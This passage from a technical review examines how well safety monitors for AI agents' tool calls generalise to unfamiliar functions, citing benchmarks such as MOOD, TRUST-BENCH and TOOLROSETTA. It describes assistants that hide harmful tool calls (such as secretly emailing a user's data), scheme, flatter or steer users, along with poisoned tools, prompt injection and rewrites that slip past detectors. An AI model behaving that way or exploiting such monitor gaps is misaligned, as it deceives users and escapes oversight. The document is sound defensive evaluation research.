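- Hidden tool use, in which the assistant makes a harmful call and conceals it
- Insecure code
- Scheming, in which the assistant's reasoning includes a hidden harmful plan
- Extreme flattery
- Controlling behaviour, in which the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions

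To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues gave a language model a definition of each failure and had it search samples of the data. It found the failure in 93 to 100% of the conversations in each test set. In the classifier's training data, it found missing tools in 1.4% of conversations, hidden tool use in 0.7%, and any one of the seven failures in at most 7.8%. The team attributes most of these training-data matches to the searching model's errors.

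They set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. To combine a classifier with a novelty detector, they added the two scores, giving the novelty score as much weight as possible without losing recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They used no unfamiliar data for either choice. The table shows recall for the classifier built from Gemma 2 9B, alone and with novelty detectors. The averages in the last row were calculated from the published figures.

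| Test set | Alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
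| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% for the classifier alone and 45.7% with both detectors, because their averages include the familiar set. With or without that set, the detectors add seven or eight percentage points.

That gain comes almost entirely from failures that don't involve functions. On missing tools, the classifier alone flagged a smaller share of deceptive conversations than of ordinary safe ones. Perplexity made both function-calling results worse, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a dilution effect, since only a few tokens in such a conversation are unusual. Mahalanobis distance helped slightly. For missing tools with this measure, the team's *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* gives 17.4% instead of 2.7%, without explaining the difference.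 Even at 17.4%, more than four in five deceptive conversations go undetected.

Training on a related failure helped much more. When the team added the hidden tool use conversations to the training data, recall on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Adding the missing tools conversations raised recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 12.3%. Making the classifier larger didn't solve the problem. The versions with 27 and 32 billion parameters still caught at most about 3% of either set.

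There is also a theoretical objection to measuring Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's own activations, as MOOD does. *Position*, a critique of such methods, gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that confidently mislabels an aeroplane. Training doesn't reward a classifier for learning features that identify things outside its classes. In MOOD, the classifier's activations worked better than those of the original language model, so the objection isn't decisive. Still, Feng and colleagues accept that a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training.

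MOOD is only partial evidence about new functions. It varies the kind of failure but not the set of functions, and it never compares familiar functions with held-out ones under the same kind of failure. Its classifiers also judge conversations, and in many of the missing tools cases the harm is a lie about a call rather than the call itself. The hidden tool use cases are closer to judging calls. In one, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant emails the user's conversation log and profile to someone else before answering. A rule requiring permission for each email recipient would stop this call without a classifier.

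### Alarms on harmless work

A new function is usually harmless, so a novelty alarm also needs a test on harmless but unfamiliar data. MOOD includes one that uses 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them, the classifier with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the classifier with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. This last combination caught fewer than one in ten of the conversations with hidden tool use, so the alarm responded to how unusual a conversation looked rather than how harmful it was.

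Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data they used to calculate the distance. The false-positive rate fell to 7.6%, still well above the 1% for familiar conversations, and recall on unsafe conversations stayed the same. This suggests that a company with a new function could remove most of the false alarms with a short period of review. But someone would have to collect the harmless examples, and an attacker could publish a function that behaves well until its users have approved enough calls. The Swahili test may also exaggerate the number of false alarms, since a new payment function is probably less unusual for a model than a new language.

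*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* raises the broader objection that a runtime monitor should catch a model's wrong predictions, which are not the same as unfamiliar inputs. A safety classifier can be right about a new function and wrong about an old one. On AgentDojo, blocking every call because the functions were new would have stopped about 40 unsafe calls that TS-Guard missed, but also about 800 safe calls that it correctly passed. That is around 20 safe calls blocked for each extra unsafe one, and the ratio would be far worse in ordinary use, where unsafe calls are much rarer.

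## What causes the change in score on a new function pool

Testers usually take a new function pool from another benchmark, whose makers also chose their own kinds of attack, wrote the sessions in their own style and had their own rule for what counts as unsafe. Any of these differences can change a detector's score, so a transfer gap doesn't by itself show that unfamiliar functions caused the errors.

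| What changes | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Names | `settle_invoice` instead of `send_payment` | Cues tied to the old names disappear |
| Domain | Door locks instead of payments | The detector may not know what is dangerous there |
| Attack type | A criminal user instead of a planted instruction | The evidence is in another part of the input |
| Writing style | A shell command instead of JSON | The call looks unlike the training data |
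| Label rule | Looking up payments for an attacker counts as safe in one pool and unsafe in the other | Answers that were right become wrong |
| Share of unsafe calls | 72% instead of 29% | F1 changes even if the detector's behaviour doesn't |

The last row uses the AgentHarm and AgentDojo parts of TS-Bench, where a detector that flags every call has F1 scores of 84% and 45%, respectively.

Safety benchmarks can differ enough to rank the same systems differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks and found inconsistent threat models and incompatible metrics. They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. Some disagreement is expected, because these benchmarks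 cover different risks, and they rank agents rather than detectors. But a tester who uses one of them as a held-out pool will be changing the threat model and the risks covered as well as the functions.

### Changed inputs and changed labels

Some of these differences change what the detector receives, while others change the correct answer. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, separate the two mathematically. They studied classifiers that learn from one source of data and then have to work on another, such as a spam filter that moves to a new user's email. Their first result, in words, is:

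error on new pool ≤ error on training pool + difference in inputs + difference in labels

The difference in labels is how often the two pools' labelling rules give the same input different labels. The difference in inputs is twice the largest gap between the pools in the probability of any set of inputs. For a held-out pool this is 2, the maximum possible value, because calls to the training functions make up 100% of the training pool and 0% of the new one. The upper bound on the error rate is then greater than 200%, so every detector satisfies it.

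Their second result is less strict, because it ignores differences that detectors of the kind in question can't pick up. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it reads:

error on new pool ≤ error on training pool + ½d + λ

Two detectors of the same kind, such as two linear classifiers, may disagree with each other more often in one pool than in the other. ½d is the largest such difference for any pair. λ is the smallest sum of error rates on the two pools that a single detector of this kind can achieve. If a detector has an error rate of 5% on the training pool, ½d is 8% and λ is 2%, its error rate on the new pool is at most 5% + 8% + 2% = 15%.

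Conflicting labels raise λ, the lowest sum of error rates that a single detector can achieve on the two pools. Suppose that 20% of the calls in each pool are the same lookups of past payments on an attacker's behalf, labeled safe in one pool and unsafe in the other. Any detector must be wrong about each of these calls in one of the pools, so λ is at least 20%. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that if λ is large, training on the first pool can't be expected to produce a good detector for the second.

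Large models can often recognise a pool by its function names. Such a model could apply each pool's own rule, which makes λ small. But two such models could also agree about every call in one pool and disagree about every call in the other, which raises ½d to 100%. The bound is therefore useless for the detectors best able to memorise names, and it mainly helps testers see which causes to look for.

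One of those checks, estimating how different two pools look, needs no safety labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that a tester can do this by training a classifier to tell the pools apart. The fewer mistakes the classifier makes, the greater the difference. A tester could repeat this with the function names removed, then the parameter names, then the agent's reasoning, to see which parts of the input distinguish the pools. To check the labels, people would have to relabel a sample from each pool using the other pool's labeling rule.

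### TRUST-BENCH and its transfer test

*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on tools that turn harmful after an agent has come to trust them. In each of the 1,970 sessions of its benchmark, TRUST-BENCH, an agent tries a tool three times and then proposes a final call, which the detector has to allow or reject. A malicious tool behaves normally during the trials and does harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition. For example, one search tool does harm when the call exports the results with cross-checking and citations switched off and requests either the latest entries or ten results. In the matching safe session, the call leaves both safeguards on and exports nothing.

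The team adapted the sessions from 1,753 tasks in five existing benchmarks. Two people independently reviewed each pair of safe and malicious versions and agreed in 94.7% of cases on whether to keep it. The team repaired and rechecked any pair that either reviewer rejected or questioned.

VISTA-Guard, the team's detector, receives a structured summary of the session. The summary includes the tool's name, the parameters of the final call, and how often the tool gave a warning, returned the wrong object or produced inconsistent results. It also includes counts of words that suggest a large impact, a bypassed check or an active safeguard. A fine-tuned language model then estimates the probability that the call is high-risk. The sample input Yan and colleagues print contains no function description, so VISTA-Guard probably has to judge a new function by its name and parameters.

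For the main test, the team divided TRUST-BENCH into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. They kept the safe and malicious versions of a case together but did not hold out functions. They set each threshold on the training data alone, choosing the one with the highest score on their own measure, called GuardedJoint. It penalises missed attacks more heavily than blocked safe calls:

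```
score = 100 − 2 × (% of malicious calls accepted) − 1.5 × (% of safe calls rejected)

TRUST-BENCH:   100 − 2 × 4.2 − 1.5 × 5.0   =  84.1
New pool:      100 − 2 × 2.4 − 1.5 × 25.5  =  56.95
```

Negative scores count as zero, so a detector that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. The two calculations use the error rates of the best version of VISTA-Guard, which the team built from Mistral-7B. Its published scores are 84.2 (averaged over the five parts) and 56.9.

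The new pool has 9,216 safe and malicious sessions from two other benchmarks, ToolEmu and SafeToolBench, with tool families that were absent from training. Yan and colleagues do not explain how they made these sessions or their safe versions, or which threshold they applied. Either choice could raise or lower the number of blocked safe calls, so the result is hard to interpret.

| Detector | TRUST-BENCH: missed / blocked | Score | New pool: missed / blocked | Score |
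|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard (Mistral-7B) | 4.2% / 5.0% | 84.2 | 2.4% / 25.5% | 56.9 |
| VISTA-Guard (Qwen2.5-7B) | 9.6% / 10.6% | 64.9 | 9.5% / 24.1% | 44.8 |
| VISTA-Guard (Llama-3.1-8B) | 4.6% / 18.8% | 62.6 | 3.4% / 37.0% | 37.8 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 9.1% / 17.7% | 55.2 | 1.6% / 31.0% | 50.3 |
| Support vector machine on word counts | 11.7% / 23.2% | 41.7 | 0.3% / 37.2% | 43.6 |
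| Gradient boosting on ten numbers | 43.8% / 36.3% | 0.0 | 26.8% / 26.0% | 7.4 |
| ToolShield | 100% / 0% | 0.0 | 8.3% / 26.7% | 43.3 |

"Missed" is the share of malicious calls that the detector accepted, and "blocked" is the share of safe calls that it rejected.

### Why VISTA-Guard lost 27 points

On the new pool, the best version of VISTA-Guard missed fewer attacks, which raised its score by 3.6 points, but it also blocked five times as many safe calls, which lowered its score by almost 31 points. The pattern was similar across all six versions, each built from a different language model. The share of safe calls blocked rose by 13.5 to 25.3 percentage points, while the share of attacks missed fell in four versions and rose by at most 2.3 percentage points in the other two.

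The published results don't include an AUROC for the new pool, so it is unclear whether VISTA-Guard became worse at telling safe calls from malicious ones or just gave both higher risk scores. In the second case, a higher threshold might recover much of the loss. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the Mistral version scored between 60.8 and 100 on the five parts of TRUST-BENCH, and its 56.9 on the new pool is only slightly below its worst result on familiar data.

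The false alarms could also have come from a cue that means something different in the new pool. Safe tools in TRUST-BENCH sometimes have ordinary faults, such as a dropped connection, whereas malicious tools can be suspiciously free of them. VISTA-Guard therefore counts a warning as evidence of safety in one of its input numbers. If the safe tools in the new pool ran without faults, the detector could mistake that for a sign of poisoning. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, the same input would then have different labels in the two pools, even though the definition of "unsafe" stayed the same. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

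Logistic regression, a far simpler model, came within seven points of VISTA-Guard on the new pool. It used only the words in the same structured summaries, giving more weight to distinctive ones. Its score fell by only 4.9 points, and it beat five of the six versions of VISTA-Guard. A model that counts words can't work out what an unfamiliar function does, so some of the words must have been useful in both pools. The safe calls in TRUST-BENCH include safeguards such as a review or an audit, and a parameter like `audit_log=true` can accompany any function. If the team made the new pool's safe calls in the same way, a detector could recognise many of them without understanding the functions.

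ToolShield's results are the clearest sign that the pools differ in more than vocabulary. It accepted every malicious call in TRUST-BENCH but caught almost 92% of those in the new pool, and its score rose from 0 to 43.3. It wasn't trained on TRUST-BENCH, so the functions in both pools should have been about equally new to it, and a harder vocabulary can't explain an improvement. The attacks in the new pool are probably more obvious, since ToolShield looks for openly dangerous calls and the TRUST-BENCH attacks were designed not to look dangerous. The input may also have changed, because Yan and colleagues describe what ToolShield received in two incompatible ways.

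Gradient boosting also did better on the new pool, with lower rates of both kinds of error. If the new pool is easier in general, VISTA-Guard's 27-point drop may understate how much the new tools lowered its score. Its low rate of missed attacks there would also be weaker evidence that it can recognise danger in an unfamiliar function.

The kind of attack can greatly change a score even when the functions stay the same. In an earlier experiment, the team took 100 sessions, 46 of them malicious, and had a language model rewrite the final parameters of the malicious calls to make them stealthier. They left the trials and the safe calls unchanged. The share of missed attacks rose from 11% to 22% for ToolShield, from 4% to 17% for an early version of VISTA-Guard, and from 2% to 80% for another method, MCPMark direct.

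Yan and colleagues report a much better result from a separate transfer test that contained only harmful sessions. They chose a threshold that flagged 5% of the safe calls in a sample of 200 TRUST-BENCH sessions, then applied it unchanged to 1,040 harmful sessions from ToolEmu and SafeToolBench. A version of VISTA-Guard that relies mainly on the call's parameters caught 99.5% of them. Recall was lowest for social media tools, at 83%. Because the test had no safe sessions, it did not measure how many ordinary calls to the same tools this detector would block. That share could be large, as it was for the other versions in the balanced test. A logistic regression model caught only 18.5% of the harmful sessions, while the one in the balanced test caught 98.4%, so the two tests must differ a lot in their inputs, thresholds or attacks.

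### The same call, written differently

The effect of writing style is easier to isolate, because a program can change how a call is written without changing what it does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, tested detectors on label-preserving rewrites of this kind. Their concern was that developers test most detectors on tidy JSON calls, while coding agents do much of their work through one or two general functions that run whatever code they receive. The electricity payment could reach a detector in any of these forms:

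```
JSON:     send_payment
          {"recipient": "40-771-882", "amount": 120, "memo": "March electricity"}

Python:   execute_python
          {"code": "send_payment(recipient='40-771-882', amount=120,
                                 memo='March electricity')"}

Shell:    execute_bash
          {"command": "send_payment --recipient 40-771-882 --amount 120
                                    --memo 'March electricity'"}
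```

The team rewrote the 1,938 calls in the AgentDojo and AgentHarm parts of TS-Bench. A program converted each Python or shell rewrite back and checked that it had recovered exactly the original function and arguments. The user's request, the history and the label stayed the same. The team also made two other versions, one that replaced the call with an ordinary English sentence and one that kept the JSON call but deleted the agent's stated reasoning.

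They also used two placebos, changes that should make no difference. One added a space at the end of the call, and the other added the definition of `execute_python` to the list of available functions without changing the call. Placebos are necessary because many models don't give the same answer every time. With only an extra space, Llama 4 Maverick changed its verdict on about 4% of calls. Adding the unused function definition raised its recall on AgentDojo by 3.7 points. Without the placebos, the team could have mistaken such changes for an effect of the rewrites.

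The results cover eleven detectors: five specialised guards, five general-purpose models, and one of those models again without access to the user's request. The table shows the first ten detectors' false-positive rates on AgentDojo and gives the changes in percentage points.

| Detector | Original calls | Change as Python | Change as shell command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 |
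| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Four of the five specialised guards blocked far more safe calls when the agent wrote them as shell commands. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron normally judge whole sessions or plans and did poorly here even on the original calls, so only the changes in their scores are of much use. TS-Guard was built to judge single calls, and its false-positive rate rose from 8% to 29%. On Agent Security Bench, which also supplied part of TS-Guard's training data, the rate rose by 37.8 percentage points.

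The increase in TS-Guard's false alarms on AgentDojo was about as large as VISTA-Guard's loss on a pool of new tools, even though the AgentDojo calls used no new functions. A rise of 20 points is therefore weak evidence of trouble with new functions unless the tester has kept the writing style the same. Because the two detectors are different, this comparison doesn't show that writing style caused VISTA-Guard's loss.

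Gemini 3.8 Flash's AgentDojo verdicts all stayed the same when the calls were rewritten as Python code or shell commands. Across both datasets, both error rates changed by at most 3.4 points for Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5. Nemotron, a weaker model, became more permissive on AgentHarm, and the share of safe calls it flagged fell by 5.8 points when they were written as shell commands. The sentence version had the smallest effect on the detectors that could process it. StepGuard, AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron couldn't process it because they need a separate function name and list of arguments.

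TS-Guard's balanced accuracy on AgentDojo fell from 90% to 83%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger argue that it became worse at distinguishing safe calls from unsafe ones, but its risk ratings may instead have all gone up. That would also explain why its recall rose by 6.6 points and its false alarms increased. If so, TS-Guard could still rank calls as well as before, and a new threshold would help, though its three possible ratings leave little room for adjustment.

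Deleting the agent's reasoning also changed many verdicts, in different directions. On AgentDojo, where the reasoning often repeats the attacker's planted instruction, the share of safe calls blocked fell by 3.2 points for Claude but rose by 11.9 points for AgentDoG. Deleting the reasoning lowered Gemini's recall on AgentHarm by 4.4 points when the user's request was also hidden, but didn't lower it when the request was included, so Gemini had probably been using the reasoning to infer what the user wanted. A pool recorded with a different agent will contain different reasoning, which can also change scores even if the functions are the same.

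A parser of about forty lines can turn the Python or shell rewrites back into the original JSON before the detector receives them, so the detector gives the same result as before. This works because the team's program produced the rewrites in a fixed, reversible form. Real agents write loops, variables and chains of commands, which a short parser can't turn back into a single call.

The experiment changes only how calls are written and keeps the same functions. `send_payment` still appears inside the shell command, with the same parameter names and description. A parser can't convert a call to `settle_invoice` into a call to `send_payment` in this way, because that requires a contract.

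### Why StepGuard may be more stable

StepGuard's stability shows that a small specialised guard doesn't have to be sensitive to writing style. It has four billion parameters, fewer than TS-Guard. Demirkiran and Ernstberger note that it was trained on different actions in the same context, but say that five guards are too few to tell which property made it stable.

The training data gives some reason to expect a stable score. The generator, StepGen, writes a session that leads to an unsafe call, then returns to the point just before that call and writes two safe endings, one where the agent refuses and one where it recognises the danger and finishes the task safely. Since everything before that point is identical, a guard can't use the user's request or the style of the conversation to distinguish the endings. StepGen also writes a harmless session with the same set of tools. For 15 especially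 sensitive tools, it pairs each unsafe call with an authorised call to the same tool.

The harmless sessions make a tool's name a weaker predictor of the label, which discourages the name lookup described earlier. In a comparison with equal amounts of training data, adding them raised F1 on the AgentHarm part of TS-Bench from 69.2% to 75.2%. One of the 15 sensitive tools is `shell_command`, so StepGuard's training data included both acceptable and unacceptable uses of a shell. That may be why StepGuard didn't treat `execute_bash` as a warning sign, though nobody has tested this by retraining it without those examples. Harmless uses of sensitive tools were still the most common kind of false alarm after this change.

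*StepGuard* includes two experiments that come closer to separating the causes of a transfer gap. The first varies the kinds of risk seen in training. The team trained one version of the guard on only two sources of risk, malicious users and instructions planted in data, and another on all eight sources in ATBench. On the other six sources, the narrower version was 74.9% accurate and the broader one 76.8%, compared with 49.6% before training. Leaving those six sources out of training therefore lowered accuracy on them by only about two points. However, the training sessions follow ATBench's own method for choosing tools and risks, so the new attacks appeared in a familiar setting.

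In the other experiment, the team retrained the guard after removing the 186 of 3,000 training sessions that contained a tool whose description had a similarity above 0.90 to that of any benchmark tool. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 80.9%. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on the AgentHarm part of TS-Bench and rose by about three points on each of the others. This is good evidence that the scores didn't depend on near-copies of the test tools. It is weaker evidence about how the guard handles truly unfamiliar functions, because the cut-off is as lenient as the one Mou and colleagues used for TS-Bench.

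### Changing one thing at a time

To find out how much of a transfer gap comes from vocabulary, a tester can apply the method Demirkiran and Ernstberger used for writing style to function definitions. The tester starts with safe and unsafe calls that the detector has not seen, all to functions from its training data. The tester then makes several versions of each case, each of which changes only one part of the function.

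| Version | `send_payment(recipient, amount, memo)` becomes | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | The same, with a space added after the call | Same |
| New name | `transfer_funds(recipient, amount, memo)` | Same |
| New parameter names | `send_payment(payee, value, note)` | Same |
| New description | "Transfers funds to another account" instead of "Send money from the user's account" | Same |
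| All three | `transfer_funds(payee, value, note)` with the new description | Same |
| New domain | `ship_parcel(address, weight, note)` | Needs checking |

In the altered-bill case, the request, the planted line and the thief's account number would stay the same in every version but the last. The last version changes the domain, so the user would ask the agent to ship a parcel, and the planted line would give the thief's address. A change of domain can also change how serious the harm is, so people need to check the labels on such versions. The other versions keep the original label, provided that the new description is as accurate as the old one and the units stay the same.

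When a function is renamed, the new name has to appear everywhere, including in the schema, earlier calls in the history and the agent's reasoning. Otherwise the mismatch may affect the detector's score. Each function should also be tested with several new names, because any single one may happen to sound alarming or harmless. Ordinary synonyms are better than random strings, which make the name unfamiliar but also remove information about what the function does.

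| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The placebo changes as many verdicts as the other versions | The differences are noise |
| A new name raises errors | The detector relies on names it has learnt |
| New parameter names raise errors | It has tied its rules to particular parameters, such as `amount` |
| A new description raises errors | It relies on the exact wording of descriptions |
| Only all three together raise errors | It can use whichever part is still familiar |
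| Only a new domain raises errors | What it knows about harm doesn't carry over, or the new cases are harder |
| None of these matters, but another benchmark lowers the score | Attack types, label rules, style or the share of unsafe calls are responsible |

The untrained model again serves as a baseline for the new domain. If its errors rise as much as the trained detector's, the new cases are probably harder. The tester should also report recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC for every version. If recall and the false-positive rate both rise while AUROC stays the same, the threshold no longer fits. If AUROC falls, the detector has become worse at ranking calls by risk.

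Suppose a detector flags 5% of safe calls in the original and placebo versions. It flags 7% when the name, parameters and description change, 12% when the domain changes as well, and 25% on a different benchmark. Of the 20-point rise, two points would come from vocabulary, five from the domain and 13 from other differences between the benchmarks. The exact shares can depend on the order of the changes, but a developer would still learn that masking function names in training could remove only a small part of the rise.

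Yan and colleagues did not run such a test, and neither did Demirkiran and Ernstberger or the TS-Guard, AgentDoG and StepGuard teams. The closest experiments each cover part of it. Ma and colleagues renamed every function for their satellite-image agent and found almost no change, but they were testing an agent, not a safety classifier. In the study of hijacked agents, a detector did much worse when tool names were hidden, but the names were removed instead of replaced, and the study did not show what the detector could have learnt from a description.

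Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The main *TOOLROSETTA* experiment cost about $200 in model fees and $32 in computing time. A program can replace names and parameters throughout a dataset, so most of the human work would be writing accurate new descriptions and checking labels in the new domain.

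## How far a transfer score predicts performance in use

A score on a held-out pool measures how well the detector handles the functions in that pool. A company that deploys the detector will use it on other functions, at a threshold it chose beforehand, and on traffic in which unsafe calls are rare. Any of these differences can make the score a poor predictor of performance in use, even if the pool passed every leakage check.

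### Functions are the sample

Suppose a held-out pool has 1,000 calls, 50 to each of 20 functions, and a detector labels 85% of them correctly. If the calls were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 points. But calls to the same function tend to share errors, and statisticians measure how strongly with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two calls to the same function are no more alike than two calls to different functions. It is 1 if the detector gets either all of a function's calls right or all of them wrong. The effective sample size is the number of independent calls that would give the same amount of information:

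effective sample = calls ÷ (1 + (calls per function − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, this comes to 1,000 ÷ 15.7, or about 64. The margin of error is then 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 64), or about 9 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 76% to 94%. Setting ρ to 0.3 assumes that accuracy varies between functions with a standard deviation of about 20 points, as it would if the detector handled most functions almost perfectly and did little better than chance on the rest.

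| Pool | Effective sample | Margin at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 calls to 20 functions | 64 | 8.8 points |
| 10,000 calls to 20 functions | 66 | 8.6 points |
| 1,000 calls to 200 functions | 455 | 3.3 points |

Ten times as many calls to the same functions would barely reduce the margin of error, but spreading the original 1,000 calls over 200 functions would cut it by more than half. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same correction to attack prompts written from shared templates, and notes that it is an approximation. With 25 prompts per template, even a weak correlation (ρ = 0.1) reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one.

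A tester can get a margin of error without knowing ρ by resampling functions, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with their held-out tools. A program draws 20 functions at random from the original 20, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It takes all the calls to each function drawn, calculates recall and the false-positive rate, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this method. For a transfer gap, the program would resample the training functions and the held-out functions separately and subtract one score from the other each time.

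With only 20 functions, the interval will probably still be too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a related formula, clustered standard errors, for questions that come in groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8 to 12% of the time. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

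All these methods also assume that the functions in the pool are a random sample of the kind the company uses. If the pool consists of public weather and travel APIs but the company's functions change medical records, an interval calculated from the pool does not account for the difference.

Companies also don't use their functions equally often. Suppose a detector blocks 2% of safe calls to each of 19 functions and 60% of those to a twentieth. Its average across the 20 functions is 4.9%. But if half of a company's safe calls go to the twentieth function, the detector will block 31% of them. If testers publish the error rates for each function, a company can weight them by its own traffic, as long as it can tell which of the tested functions its own resemble.

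### Rotating the held-out group

A single pool of held-out functions may happen to be easy or hard. To reduce this risk, a tester can divide 60 functions into six groups of ten and train six detectors, each without one of the groups. The tester sets each detector's threshold using its training functions, then runs it on calls to the group it hasn't seen, so that every function is tested once as a new function. If the groups are domains such as payments or email, the tester can also see which domain a detector handles worst without training on it.

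Rotation requires training six detectors instead of one, and their scores aren't independent because the detectors share most of their training data. Rotation also tests a training method rather than a finished product, because the company would probably deploy a seventh detector trained on all 60 functions.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to test detectors on new kinds of attack. The researchers recorded 4,047 sessions in which an agent worked with real tools, some of which they had tampered with. For each session they kept the application evidence, which includes the tool definitions and the agent's transcript, and the kernel evidence, a log of what the tools asked the operating system to do. A tampered tool that secretly copies a password file may leave no trace in the transcript but will show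 up in the log.

The team split the data in two ways. The ordinary split has five parts, or folds, with every kind of attack in both training and test data. The harder split has seven folds, each of which leaves out of training one family of attacks, such as stealing credentials, and the harmless sessions from the servers and tools those attacks used. Otherwise, a detector could recognise the harmless test sessions by their familiar servers and appear to be good at spotting new attacks.

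The table shows AUROC for three of the ten detectors. The figure after ± is the average standard error within a fold. The team calculated it by resampling whole groups of sessions, with malicious sessions grouped by attack and harmless ones by server or tool.

| Detector | Evidence | Ordinary folds | Attack family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | Both | 0.988 ± 0.004 | 0.850 ± 0.059 |
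| XGBoost (decision trees) | Application | 0.922 ± 0.016 | 0.703 ± 0.076 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Both | 0.984 ± 0.006 | 0.791 ± 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Kernel | 0.977 ± 0.008 | 0.922 ± 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Application | 0.925 ± 0.017 | 0.688 ± 0.086 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | Both | 0.847 ± 0.025 | 0.829 ± 0.049 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | Application | 0.713 ± 0.032 | 0.705 ± 0.078 |

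A developer relying on ordinary folds would have chosen the wrong version of the Llama detector. On those folds, the version with both kinds of evidence scored slightly higher than the one with kernel evidence alone, but it scored 13 points lower on new attack families. The ordinary folds also exaggerated the benefit of training. With application evidence, which is closest to what a tool-call detector receives, the fine-tuned Llama model scored 21 points higher than the prompted Qwen model on familiar attacks but about the same on new ones. The Qwen model is much larger and received 14 labelled example sessions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

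An average over folds can hide large differences between them. King and colleagues published results for each attack family for another detector, BERT, a small language model that received summaries of the kernel log. Its average AUROC was 0.836, but it scored 0.997 on attacks that persist by corrupting logs or memory and 0.606 on prompt injection. A company worried mainly about prompt injection would overestimate the detector if it relied on the average.

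These results can't serve as estimates for new functions, because the study holds out families of attacks rather than functions. Even when the team removed a server's harmless sessions from training, the server could still appear there with a different kind of attack, so its functions weren't necessarily new. The detectors also judged completed sessions. A tester could reuse the design by replacing the attack families with groups of functions.

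A change of agent can also lower a detector's score. King and colleagues tested four of the detectors on 592 sessions that a different model, Devstral 2, had produced in a different agent program, using attack families the detectors had been trained on. Three detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.84, but TabPFN, a model for tabular data, scored only 0.662. The team traced the problem to one input, the number of files used in the temporary folder `/tmp`. That number was above zero in every original session, because Claude Code writes files there, but was zero in 57% of the new ones.

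### Thresholds on new functions

If new functions raise all of a detector's risk scores equally, its AUROC doesn't change, but more safe calls cross a fixed threshold. Suppose that the scores of safe calls to familiar functions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that those of unsafe calls follow the same curve around 3.3. The threshold is 1.64. On new functions, every score is one point higher:

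| | Familiar functions | New functions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 95% | 99.6% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 26% |

A tester who reported only AUROC would conclude that the detector transfers perfectly, even though it now blocks a quarter of safe calls. VISTA-Guard's false rejections rose by a similar amount on its new pool.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses "calibration transfer" to mean that a threshold keeps its intended false-positive rate on other harmless data. A detector can have a high AUROC on several tasks without calibration transfer between them. *SpecGuard* (2026), a method for detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), had an AUROC of 0.979 on chat, 1.000 on mathematics and 0.965 on programming, but the normal range of its scores moved so much between tasks that a threshold set on one could be badly wrong for another.

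In other cases, the scores don't reliably rank attacks above harmless inputs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. On instructions planted in documents, their AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.62, close to guessing. One detector still missed at least 98% of these attacks after its threshold was recalibrated on the harmless documents from the same test.

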